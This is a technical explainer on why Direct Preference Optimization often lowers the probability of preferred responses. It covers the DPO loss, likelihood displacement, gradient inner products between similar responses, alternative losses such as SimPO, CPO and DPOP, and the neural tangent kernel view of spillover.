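# How similarity between training examples lowers the probability of preferred responses in preference fine-tuning

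## Preference fine-tuning and the falling probability of preferred responses

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one a judge preferred, and train the model to favour that response over the other. A widely used method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

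In 2024 several research groups reported that DPO often makes preferred responses less probable than they were before training, even as the training loss falls and the gap in probability between preferred and rejected responses widens. One proposed cause is that the two responses in a pair are often so similar that lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of the preferred one.

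### Tokens, log-probabilities and training steps

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because products of many small numbers are awkward, researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $y_k$ for its $k$-th token, $y_{<k}$ for the tokens before that one, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. The log-probability of the response is then

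$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The probability of the response is their product, 0.09, and its log-probability is the sum of their natural logarithms, about −2.41. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and long responses have very low ones. For example, a response of fifty tokens, each with probability 0.37, has a log-probability of about −50. A drop of one in log-probability divides the probability by about 2.7, and a drop of ten divides it by about 22,000.

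A large model has billions of parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce a number called the loss. The gradient of a quantity lists how fast that quantity changes as each parameter changes. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss and moves all the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The same parameters produce the probabilities of every response to every prompt, so a step aimed at one response generally changes the probabilities of others too. Spillover is the change in one response's probability caused by an update on another.

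### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

Preference training normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to raise the log-probability of given responses. These responses can come from a separate dataset or be the preferred responses from the preference data. Rafailov and colleagues proposed using the preferred responses when the model that generated the pairs is not available. Preference training starts from the SFT model, and a frozen copy of that model becomes the reference model, against which DPO measures change. If SFT used the preferred responses, their probability has already been raised when preference training begins.

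One of the two sources of these pairs is the SFT model itself. In the original DPO recipe, developers sample two responses from the SFT model and ask people which is better. In a recent version described in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers generated several candidates per prompt from each SFT model, had a second language model score them, and paired the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one. They dropped pairs in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

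The alternative is a fixed dataset of responses from other models. UltraFeedback, a common choice, contains different language models' answers to each prompt, judged by GPT-4. In some of its pairs, the two responses barely differ. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reprints a pair in which the preferred response is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the dispreferred one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler". In another of the paper's examples, both responses are "Female."

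### The DPO loss

For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and dispreferred response $y^-$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

averaged over all pairs in the dataset. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Each fraction compares a response's current probability with its probability under the reference model, so both logarithms are zero when training starts from that model. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and its output here is the model's implied probability that $y^+$ beats $y^-$. The positive constant $\beta$ comes from a penalty on straying from the reference model, and a larger value means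 a stronger penalty.

The terms regroup in a useful way. Call the difference $\log \pi(y^+\mid x) - \log \pi(y^-\mid x)$ the margin, and write $M_\theta$ for the margin under the current model and $M_{\text{ref}}$ for the margin under the reference model. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}}]\big).$$

Because $M_{\text{ref}}$ is fixed, training can lower the loss on a pair only by raising $M_\theta$, and any change that raises it by the same amount reduces the loss equally. The invented numbers below show three outcomes for one pair, with $\beta = 0.1$.

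| | Preferred log-probability | Dispreferred log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −52 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Both fall | −60 | −80 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Preferred rises, dispreferred falls | −45 | −65 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Both rise | −30 | −50 | 20 | 0.15 |

In the "both fall" row, the preferred response has become about 22,000 times less likely, yet the loss is the same as in the row where its probability rose. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this under-specification, meaning that the loss specifies how the difference between the two log-probabilities should change but not how each should change. When they trained on summaries of Reddit posts, both log-probabilities rose in some runs and both fell in others, and the margin grew in either case. Several related methods share this weakness with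 DPO because their losses also depend on the model only through the margin.

The early expectation was more optimistic, and the gradient of the loss shows where it came from. Write $g_w$ for the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and $g_l$ for that of the dispreferred one (the letters stand for winner and loser). For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta[M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}}]\big)\,\big[g_w - g_l\big].$$

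The factor in front of the square brackets sets the strength of the step. In the invented example, its $\sigma$ part starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.14 when the margin reaches 20, so the steps weaken but do not stop. The brackets contain an upward push on the preferred response and an equally weighted downward push on the dispreferred one. Both pushes act on the same parameters in the same step, so the effect on the preferred response depends on their sum. Rafailov and colleagues described the update as increasing the likelihood of preferred responses and decreasing that of dispreferred ones, which is true of each push taken alone.

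A developer who watches only the usual training statistics can miss the fall in the preferred response's probability. One common statistic is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has become more likely, relative to the dispreferred one, than it was under the reference model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that this statistic can improve while both responses lose probability.

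### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the fall its usual name, likelihood displacement, and a definition. Take a model before and after training with a preference loss, and suppose the training did reduce the loss. Displacement has occurred for a single pair if

$$\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+\mid x) < \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+\mid x).$$

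Likelihood displacement has occurred for a dataset if the average of $\log \pi(y^+\mid x)$ over its pairs is lower after training than before. The definition concerns only the preferred response, but if a pair's margin grew while the probability of its preferred response fell, the probability of its dispreferred response must have fallen further. Because the dataset definition uses an average, it can hold even when many preferred responses become more likely, and a dataset with a rising average can still contain preferred responses whose probability fell sharply. Other names are also used. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) use "probability displacement" for a more drastic effect, the tendency of both probabilities to approach zero.

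The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so any probability the preferred response loses goes to other responses. If the dispreferred response also loses probability, the gain goes to responses outside the pair. For a long response, the amount is tiny. A log-probability of −50 is a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², and losing all of it would not noticeably change what the model writes. The fall is still worrying because the same update may have changed the probabilities of many related responses. When answers are one word long, a single response can hold most of the probability, and losing it visibly changes what the model writes.

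Whether displacement does harm depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one. In some of their tests, the preferred answer was "Yes" and the probability moved to the same word with a leading space or a lowercase first letter, which is harmless. They call displacement catastrophic if the responses that gain are much worse. For example, when they trained models to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In safety training, probability can similarly move from refusals to answers that comply with a dangerous request.

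How much harm displacement does depends partly on the task. An open-ended question has many good answers, so probability lost by one can move to another. Razin and colleagues take DPO's successes in general instruction following as a sign that displacement is often benign there. But a mathematics problem has few correct solutions, so nearly all the probability that a correct one loses goes to wrong answers.

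### The first reports and the suspicion about similar pairs

The earliest of the 2024 reports was *Smaug*, which Arka Pal and colleagues released in February. Hui Yuan and colleagues summarise it as finding that preferred responses lost log-probability during DPO when the edit distance within pairs was small, meaning that a few changes would turn one response into the other. Pal's group proposed a modified loss that adds a penalty when the preferred response's probability drops below its reference value.

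Four more reports followed in April. Lifan Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, found that DPO lowered their models' scores on most benchmarks and made preferred responses less likely than under the reference model. Two other preference methods kept preferred responses more likely than under the reference model and gave better results. They attributed DPO's problems to its objective, which depends on the difference between the two responses' rewards and not on their absolute values. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, found that the probability of preferred responses also fell on grade-school mathematics problems. It fell more steeply when they had first run SFT on the preferred responses, and rose when they added a loss term for the preferred response's own log-probability. Rafailov,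 Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From $r$ to $Q^*$*, found that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell after an SFT stage but showed little trend without one. They argued that the decline should be expected after SFT.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, came closest to the similarity explanation. When they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the AlpacaFarm dataset, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, the preferred response's log-probability rose and the dispreferred one's fell. They attributed this to UltraFeedback's pairing of responses from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which makes the two responses more distinct in meaning. A large enough model, they argued,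 can then raise the probability of one while lowering that of the other. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the model, its size, the dataset and the starting point all changed between the two runs. The near-duplicate pairs that Yang and colleagues reprint also come from UltraFeedback, the supposedly distinct dataset. Tajwar and colleagues listed data size and model capacity as factors alongside similarity.

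Razin and colleagues later wrote that Pal's and Tajwar's groups had "informally claimed" that similar pairs were responsible, and aimed to formalize the claim mathematically. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still refers to recent work suggesting a link between displacement and similar pairs, and Pipano and colleagues describe the theoretical understanding of displacement as partial.

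The hypothesis is that a training step that lowers the probability of the dispreferred response also lowers the probability of similar responses, often including the preferred one. When this spillover is stronger than the direct increase from training on the preferred response, the preferred response loses probability even though the margin between the two grows. To first order, the strength of the spillover depends on the gradient inner product, which measures how far the gradients of the two log-probabilities point the same way. Edit distance and difference in meaning are different measures of similarity, and neither necessarily matches how similarly the network processes the responses. If the hypothesis is right, then under otherwise equal training, pairs that are more alike should show larger falls, and removing such pairs or weakening the spillover between their responses should shrink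 the fall. Both predictions could hold even if similarity explains only a small part of the fall on ordinary datasets.

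## Theory: how an update on one response changes the probability of another

For a small training step, the gradients of the two log-probabilities determine the size and direction of the spillover from one response to another.

### One step, two responses

Write $g_y$ for the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. If a training step moves the parameters by a small amount $\delta$, then

$$\log \pi_{\theta+\delta}(y\mid x) \approx \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) + g_y\cdot\delta .$$

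This is a first-order Taylor expansion. It treats the log-probability as a straight line near the current parameters and ignores its curvature. Now suppose the step raises the probability of a different response, $y'$, by moving along that response's gradient, so that $\delta = \eta\, g_{y'}$ for a step size $\eta$. Substituting this into the expansion gives the spillover onto $y$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y\mid x) \approx \eta\; g_y\cdot g_{y'} .$$

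A step that lowers the probability of $y'$ has the same effect with the sign reversed.

In a toy model with two parameters, suppose the log-probabilities of $y$ and $y'$ have gradients $g_y = (2, 1)$ and $g_{y'} = (1, 3)$. Their inner product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. With a step size of 0.01, a step along $g_{y'}$ raises the log-probability of $y'$ by about 0.10 and that of $y$ by about 0.05. A step in the opposite direction lowers both by the same amounts. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that the effect is symmetric for one-step updates, so a step along $g_y$ with the same step size would also change the log-probability of $y'$ by about 0.05.

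The inner product also equals $\rho\,\lVert g_y\rVert\,\lVert g_{y'}\rVert$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the norm (length) of a gradient and $\rho$ is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The inner product can therefore be large because the two gradients point the same way or because they are long.

### What a DPO step does to each response

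Yuan and colleagues applied this expansion to DPO. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ again standing for the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred log-probabilities, one step on a single pair moves the parameters by

$$\delta = C\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta[M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}}]\big).$$

The factor $C$ is positive and shrinks as the margin grows. Taking the inner product of this step with each gradient gives the two changes:

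$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+\mid x) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big),$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^-\mid x) \approx C\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

The squared norms are the direct effects of pushing the preferred response up ($\lVert g_w\rVert^2$) and the dispreferred one down ($\lVert g_l\rVert^2$). The inner product is the effect of each push on the other response, and it has the same size in both lines. When it is positive, pushing the dispreferred response down lowers the log-probability of the preferred one by as much as pushing the preferred response up raises that of the dispreferred one. Yuan and colleagues call this mutual dependence "gradient entanglement".

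Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin:

$$\Delta M \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - 2\,g_w\cdot g_l + \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big) = C\,\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so to first order the margin never shrinks, whatever the inner product. This means the probability of the preferred response cannot fall while that of the dispreferred response rises. Three outcomes remain, shown here with invented numbers.

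| Outcome | Condition on $g_w\cdot g_l$ | $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | $g_w\cdot g_l$ | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred rises, dispreferred falls | Below both squared norms | 4 | 9 | 2 | +2C | −7C |
| Both fall | Above $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | 4 | 9 | 5 | −1C | −4C |
| Both rise | Above $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$, below $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | 9 | 4 | 5 | +4C | +1C |

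In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on the Anthropic-HH dataset and found that the log-probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred responses fell over the whole training run. The preferred log-probability fell by 11.90 and the dispreferred one by 26.35, so the margin grew by 14.45.

The last two rows of the table have the same inner product and the same cosine similarity, 5/6, but opposite outcomes. The only difference is which gradient is longer. Similarity alone therefore cannot make the preferred response fall. In terms of the cosine, it falls when

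$$\rho > \frac{\lVert g_w\rVert}{\lVert g_l\rVert}.$$

If the two gradients are equally long, the update never lowers the preferred response's probability, however similar the responses are. If the dispreferred gradient is five times as long, any cosine similarity above 0.2 is enough to lower it. Yuan and colleagues report that the dispreferred gradient is often the longer one, which makes both probabilities more likely to fall together than to rise together.

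With the norms held fixed, a larger inner product always leaves the preferred response with a lower probability after the update, though whether that probability falls overall depends on the norms. But the norms rarely stay fixed as responses become more alike. Two identical responses have identical gradients, so the DPO step is zero and neither probability changes. Nearly identical gradients produce a very small step. The largest falls per step should come from pairs whose gradients point in nearly the same direction, with the dispreferred response's gradient clearly longer. The rule that more similar pairs produce larger falls can therefore fail for the most similar pairs. Repeated training may partly make up for the small steps, because a pair whose margin barely grows keeps a large $C$.

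### Losses that weight the two responses differently

DPO pushes on the two responses with equal strength. To cover other losses, Yuan and colleagues introduce two weights, $d_w$ for the upward push on the preferred response and $d_l$ for the downward push on the dispreferred one. For a loss $\mathcal{L}$, the weights are

$$d_w = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi(y^+\mid x)}, \qquad d_l = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi(y^-\mid x)} .$$

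A step then moves the parameters by $\eta\,(d_w g_w - d_l g_l)$, and the two changes become

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+\mid x) \approx \eta\,\big(d_w\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - d_l\, g_w\cdot g_l\big),$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^-\mid x) \approx \eta\,\big(d_w\, g_w\cdot g_l - d_l\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

The derivation in Yuan and colleagues' appendix drops a minus sign from the gradient of the general loss, but these final equations are correct. When both weights are positive, the probability of the preferred response rises if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is below $(d_w/d_l)\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, and the probability of the dispreferred response falls if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is below $(d_l/d_w)\lVert g_l\rVert^2$. Raising $d_w/d_l$ makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

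Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, combine the two conditions into a range for the ratio. When the cosine similarity is positive, which they find is typical in fine-tuning, the preferred response holds or gains probability and the dispreferred one holds or loses it if

$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_w\rVert} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\lVert g_l\rVert}{\lVert g_w\rVert}.$$

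They call this range the disentanglement band. In the "both fall" example above, it runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is too low, so both responses fall. A ratio of 1.5 would give changes of +1 for the preferred response and −1.5 for the rejected one, in units of $\eta d_l$, and a ratio above 1.8 would make both rise. The band narrows as the gradients become more similar. As $\rho$ approaches 1, it shrinks toward the single value $\lVert g_l\rVert/\lVert g_w\rVert$, so almost any fixed ratio falls outside it.

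Unequal weights also remove DPO's guarantee that the margin grows. In the same example, a ratio of 5 raises the preferred response by 15 units and the dispreferred one by 16, so the margin shrinks.

The table gives the weights for DPO and three alternatives. $L_w$ and $L_l$ are the lengths of the preferred and dispreferred responses in tokens, $\lambda$ is a positive constant chosen by the developer, and $s$ is a positive factor that multiplies both weights and cancels in the ratio.

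| Loss | $d_w$ | $d_l$ | $d_w/d_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta s$ | $\beta s$ | $1$ |
| SimPO | $\beta s/L_w$ | $\beta s/L_l$ | $L_l/L_w$ |
| CPO | $\beta s+\lambda$ | $\beta s$ | $1+\lambda/(\beta s)$ |
| DPOP, preferred response below its reference probability | $(\beta+\lambda)s$ | $\beta s$ | $1+\lambda/\beta$ |
| DPOP, preferred response above its reference probability | $\beta s$ | $\beta s$ | $1$ |

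SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. This makes it easier than under DPO for the preferred response's probability to rise if the dispreferred response is longer, and harder if it is shorter. With 20 preferred tokens and 30 dispreferred ones, the ratio of dispreferred to preferred length is 1.5, which falls inside the band in the running example. Swapping the lengths gives a ratio of 2/3, and the preferred response's probability falls faster than under DPO.

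Yuan and colleagues argue that SimPO's condition is more lenient when the two responses differ greatly in length, because the longer response may have a much longer gradient. If gradient length grew in proportion to response length, SimPO's ratio would be exactly in the middle of the band. But near-duplicate responses usually have almost the same number of tokens, so their ratio stays close to 1, and SimPO does little for the pairs that proponents of the similarity explanation worry about most. Yuan and colleagues make the same argument about IPO, another margin-based loss, but it applies only to a widely used software version that averages over tokens, because IPO's published form has equal weights.

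CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) also drops the reference model, and it adds an SFT term on the preferred response. That term raises $d_w$ by $\lambda$ and leaves $d_l$ unchanged, so the preferred response's condition is always looser than under DPO. The ratio $d_w/d_l$ also changes during training, because $s=\sigma(-\beta M_\theta)$ shrinks as the margin grows while $\lambda$ stays the same. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.025$, the ratio is 1.5 at a margin of zero and about 3.1 at a margin of 20. If the gradients stayed as they were in the example, training would begin inside the band and later raise the probability of both responses. Chen and colleagues observed CPO runs at or above the upper edge of the band. The log-probability term that Pang and colleagues added in their mathematics experiments raises $d_w$ in the same way.

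SLiC-HF, an older loss with an SFT term, is the extreme case. Once the margin passes a set threshold, $d_l$ drops to zero and only the SFT term remains. The log-probability of the preferred response then rises by $\eta\lambda\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, and the log-probability of a dispreferred response with a similar gradient also rises.

In DPOP, the modified loss from Pal's group, the ratio is 1, as in DPO, until the preferred response drops below its reference probability, so DPOP does not prevent an initial fall. Below that point, the penalty raises the ratio to $1+\lambda/\beta$. The preferred response's probability recovers if this ratio exceeds the lower edge of the band, which in the example requires $\lambda$ to be at least a quarter of $\beta$. Unlike CPO's ratio, DPOP's does not grow with the margin.

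Other designs reduce $d_l$ instead. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the dispreferred term by a gate between 0 and 1, so the ratio becomes one divided by the gate. In one version, the gate shrinks as the geometric mean of the dispreferred response's token probabilities falls, which sharply weakens the push against a response that already has a low probability. At their default settings, a mean of 0.10 gives a ratio of 2 and a mean of 0.05 gives about 13.

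Some losses have no shared margin. In DIL-BCE, a loss derived from imitation learning, $d_w$ depends only on the preferred response and $d_l$ only on the dispreferred one. The downward push fades as the dispreferred response becomes less likely, even if the preferred response's probability is also falling. Chen and colleagues call such losses disentangled, but the spillover term $d_l\,g_w\cdot g_l$ remains because the two responses still share parameters, and the loss controls only how strongly it pushes on each.

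Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its norm before taking the difference, which puts the ratio at the centre of the band. The log-probability of the preferred response then changes in proportion to $\lVert g_w\rVert(1-\rho)$, which is never negative. In reward calibration, Chen and colleagues rescale the two gradients during training, aiming for the same ratio. Similar responses remain hard to separate with either method. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, the factor $1-\rho$ is only 0.01, so both probabilities barely change.

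### The similarity kernel

The inner product summarises billions of parameters in one number. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break the same effect into three parts, which helps to show where it comes from. Start with a single next token. Let $x_u$ be the text before the token in the training update, $y_u$ that token, and $x_o$ some other text after which one observes the model's predictions. Let $z(x)$ be the list of scores the network gives to all the tokens in the vocabulary after text $x$. Then

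$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid x_o) = -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u) + O(\eta^2).$$

The left side gives the change in log-probability of each possible next token after $x_o$. The last term stands for errors that shrink with the square of the step size.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the formula step by step, starting from the same Taylor expansion as above. The chain rule splits the gradient at $x_o$ into two factors, the derivative of the log-probabilities with respect to the scores and the derivative of the scores with respect to the parameters. It splits the loss gradient at $x_u$ in the same way. The two derivatives with respect to the parameters are adjacent in the resulting expression, and their product is the kernel $\mathcal{K}$.

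The loss residual $\mathcal{G}$ drives the update. For SFT, it is the model's predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the target token and 0 everywhere else. If the model already gives the target a probability of 0.9, the residual at the target is only −0.1, compared with −0.9 at a probability of 0.1.

The kernel $\mathcal{K}$, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, determines how that push on one text affects the other. It is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is the inner product of the gradient of one token's score after $x_o$ and the gradient of one token's score after $x_u$. Ren and Sutherland interpret it as a model-specific measure of similarity, since a larger kernel generally means that training on $x_u$ has more influence on predictions after $x_o$.

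The softmax term $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. Adding the same number to every score does not change the probabilities, so $\mathcal{A}$ subtracts the probability-weighted average change from each token's change.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but hardly changes the predictions for an image of a 0. These effects accumulate over many steps, and the trained network gives the label "9" a higher probability than other wrong labels for an image of a 4.

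The decomposition and the inner product describe the same quantity. Let $e_y$ be the list with 1 at token $y$ and 0 elsewhere, and write $\pi_o$ and $\pi_u$ for the predictions after $x_o$ and $x_u$. For one token in each context, the inner product of the log-probability gradients is

$$g_o\cdot g_u = (e_{y_o}-\pi_o)^{\top}\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,(e_{y_u}-\pi_u).$$

The left factor is the row of $\mathcal{A}$ for the observed token, and the right factor is $-\mathcal{G}$. For whole responses, the inner product is the sum of such terms over every pair of tokens, one from each response. A DPO step combines a residual for the preferred response with one of opposite sign for the dispreferred response, and scales both by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta[M_\theta-M_{\text{ref}}])$.

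A large kernel does not guarantee a positive inner product. Suppose two different one-token responses follow the same prompt, the model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the kernel is a positive number $k$ times the identity matrix. The inner product is then $-0.5k$, because the two probabilities sum to 1 and lowering one raises the other. When the same token appears in similar contexts in both responses, the inner product tends to be positive. Raising the probability of one response can therefore raise the other's token probabilities at some positions and lower them at others.

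The residuals also help explain the difference in gradient norms. In a vocabulary of two tokens, the residual for a token with probability 0.1 is nine times as long as for one with probability 0.9. If the kernels are comparable, less likely tokens have longer gradients. SFT on the preferred responses shortens their residuals, and later preference training lengthens the residuals of dispreferred tokens by pushing their probabilities towards zero. Both changes make it easier for the preferred response's probability to fall. This fits the steeper falls that Pang and colleagues found after SFT, though SFT also raises the probability of similar dispreferred responses, which should offset part of the effect.

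In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the kernel between prompts during SFT. They trained language models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They compared 25 harmful prompts, 25 ordinary prompts and 25 harmless look-alikes, such as "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. The kernel between harmful prompts and look-alikes stayed high and fairly stable throughout training, and the trained models refused more than 20% of look-alikes.

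We would expect this pattern if refusals spilled over between similar prompts. But Lu and colleagues analysed only the first token of each response and used an approximation of the kernel. They also reduced the kernel to its overall size, which discards the signs of its entries. A high value therefore suggests that the influence could be strong but does not indicate its direction.

### How far a one-step account reaches

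The equations are exact only for infinitely small steps. Chen and colleagues derive them by treating training as a continuous flow, and use them to find the signs of the changes, not exact trajectories. Ren argues that for ordinary steps, the error is negligible over a short stretch of training with a small learning rate but can matter over a long run.

The first-order formula also tends to overestimate a response's log-probability after an update. A token's log-probability is a concave function of the scores (its graph bends downwards), so a straight-line estimate is never too low. For example, if a token has probability 0.5 in a vocabulary of two and its score rises by 2, the estimated change in log-probability is +1 and the true change is +0.57. If its score falls by 2, the estimate is −1 and the true change is −1.43. If scores were linear in the parameters, no preferred response could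 end up with a higher log-probability than the formula predicts, and most would end up slightly lower. Scores in a deep network are not linear, so this is only a tendency, and it is weak at small step sizes.

Over many steps, the gradients change, and a pair can move from one outcome to another. The analysis is simplest if the kernel stays almost constant, as it does in very wide networks trained with small steps. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with such a kernel when a penalty keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values. Ren makes the weaker assumption that the ranking of which examples influence which others stays roughly stable. The residuals can still change under either condition, so $g_w\cdot g_l$ would not stay constant even if the kernel did.

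Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets with responses such as "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment". The preferred log-probability fell even though the measured gradients satisfied the condition for a rise. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. Another explanation may be that the condition describes one pair trained alone. In their dataset, the preferred response for one tweet is the dispreferred response for another, so updates on other pairs push its probability down.

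In ordinary training, each step averages the gradients of a batch of pairs, so a response's own pair determines only part of the update. The optimizer also changes the update. Developers commonly use AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients and carries over some of the movement from earlier steps, so the parameters no longer move exactly along $g_w-g_l$. The change in a response's probability then depends on an inner product that gives some parameters more weight than others. This can differ in size and even in sign from the unweighted inner product that researchers usually report.

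## Theory: which features make two responses similar to the model

The gradient inner product between two responses is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. To predict when it will be large, researchers have looked for features they can inspect directly, such as shared wording or the network's intermediate vectors. They have not settled on one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* points out that the groups who attribute the drop in the preferred response's probability to similar pairs measured similarity with different metrics. The choice of metric matters because the theories behind these metrics single out different pairs.

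### Shared text around a single difference

If each word and the comma count as one token, the responses "The capital is Paris, as most people know" and "The capital is Lyon, as most people know" are equally long and differ in one token. For pairs like this, Yuan and colleagues calculated how one DPO step changes the log-probability of each token in the preferred response. They used a heavily simplified network in which the only trainable parameters are the scores at each position, and a change at one position has no effect at any other.

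Before the point where the two responses differ, their tokens are identical and follow the same text. The preferred response pushes the probability of these tokens up exactly as much as the dispreferred response pushes it down, so the two effects cancel.

At the difference, the text so far is still the same, but the two tokens compete. If the model gives "Paris" probability $p_+$ and "Lyon" probability $p_-$, the log-probability of "Paris" changes by about $C(1-p_+ + p_-)$, where $C$ is the positive step factor from the previous section. This change is never negative. (The main text of the paper has the two probabilities swapped, but the proof in the appendix has them in this order.)

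After the difference, the same token follows slightly different text. Write $\pi_i^+$ and $\pi_i^-$ for the model's predictions at position $i$ after the preferred and dispreferred text, and $e_{y_i}$ for the list with 1 at the shared token and 0 elsewhere. The change is then

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_i^+\mid x, y_{<i}^+) \approx C\,(e_{y_i}-\pi_i^+)\cdot(\pi_i^- - \pi_i^+).$$

The sign of the change depends on an assumption the paper takes from Pal's group. At every position after the difference, the model must give the shared token at least as much probability after the preferred text as after the dispreferred text, and every other token at most as much. Under this assumption, the change is never positive. The downward push is stronger because the shared token is less probable after "Lyon", and less probable tokens have larger residuals.

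In a vocabulary of two tokens, the formula becomes $2C(1-q_+)(q_- - q_+)$, where $q_+$ and $q_-$ are the probabilities of the shared token after the preferred and dispreferred text. With $q_+ = 0.9$ and $q_- = 0.7$, each shared token loses $0.04C$. If "Paris" and "Lyon" each start with a probability of 0.5, "Paris" gains $C$, and 25 such tokens cancel the gain. But if earlier SFT has raised "Paris" to 0.9 and left "Lyon" at 0.1, "Paris" gains only $0.2C$, and five tokens cancel it. Each additional shared token adds a loss, or at best zero, so longer shared endings lower the preferred response's probability more.

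The conclusion can reverse if the assumption fails. With $q_+ = 0.7$ and $q_- = 0.9$, for example, the ending is more likely after the dispreferred token, and each shared token gains $0.12C$. SFT on the preferred responses makes the assumption more plausible, because it trains the model to produce the ending after the preferred token. For pairs whose preferred responses were not used in SFT, there is no general reason to expect the assumption to hold.

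The proof also has a gap, because it assumes the spillover after the point where the responses differ instead of deriving it. If the scores at each position really were separate parameters, the scores after "Paris" would be separate from those after "Lyon", and lowering one set would not change the other. But the proof subtracts one gradient from the other as if the two responses shared these scores. Some spillover is reasonable to expect, since a real network uses the same parameters to process both texts, but we cannot infer its strength from the theorem.

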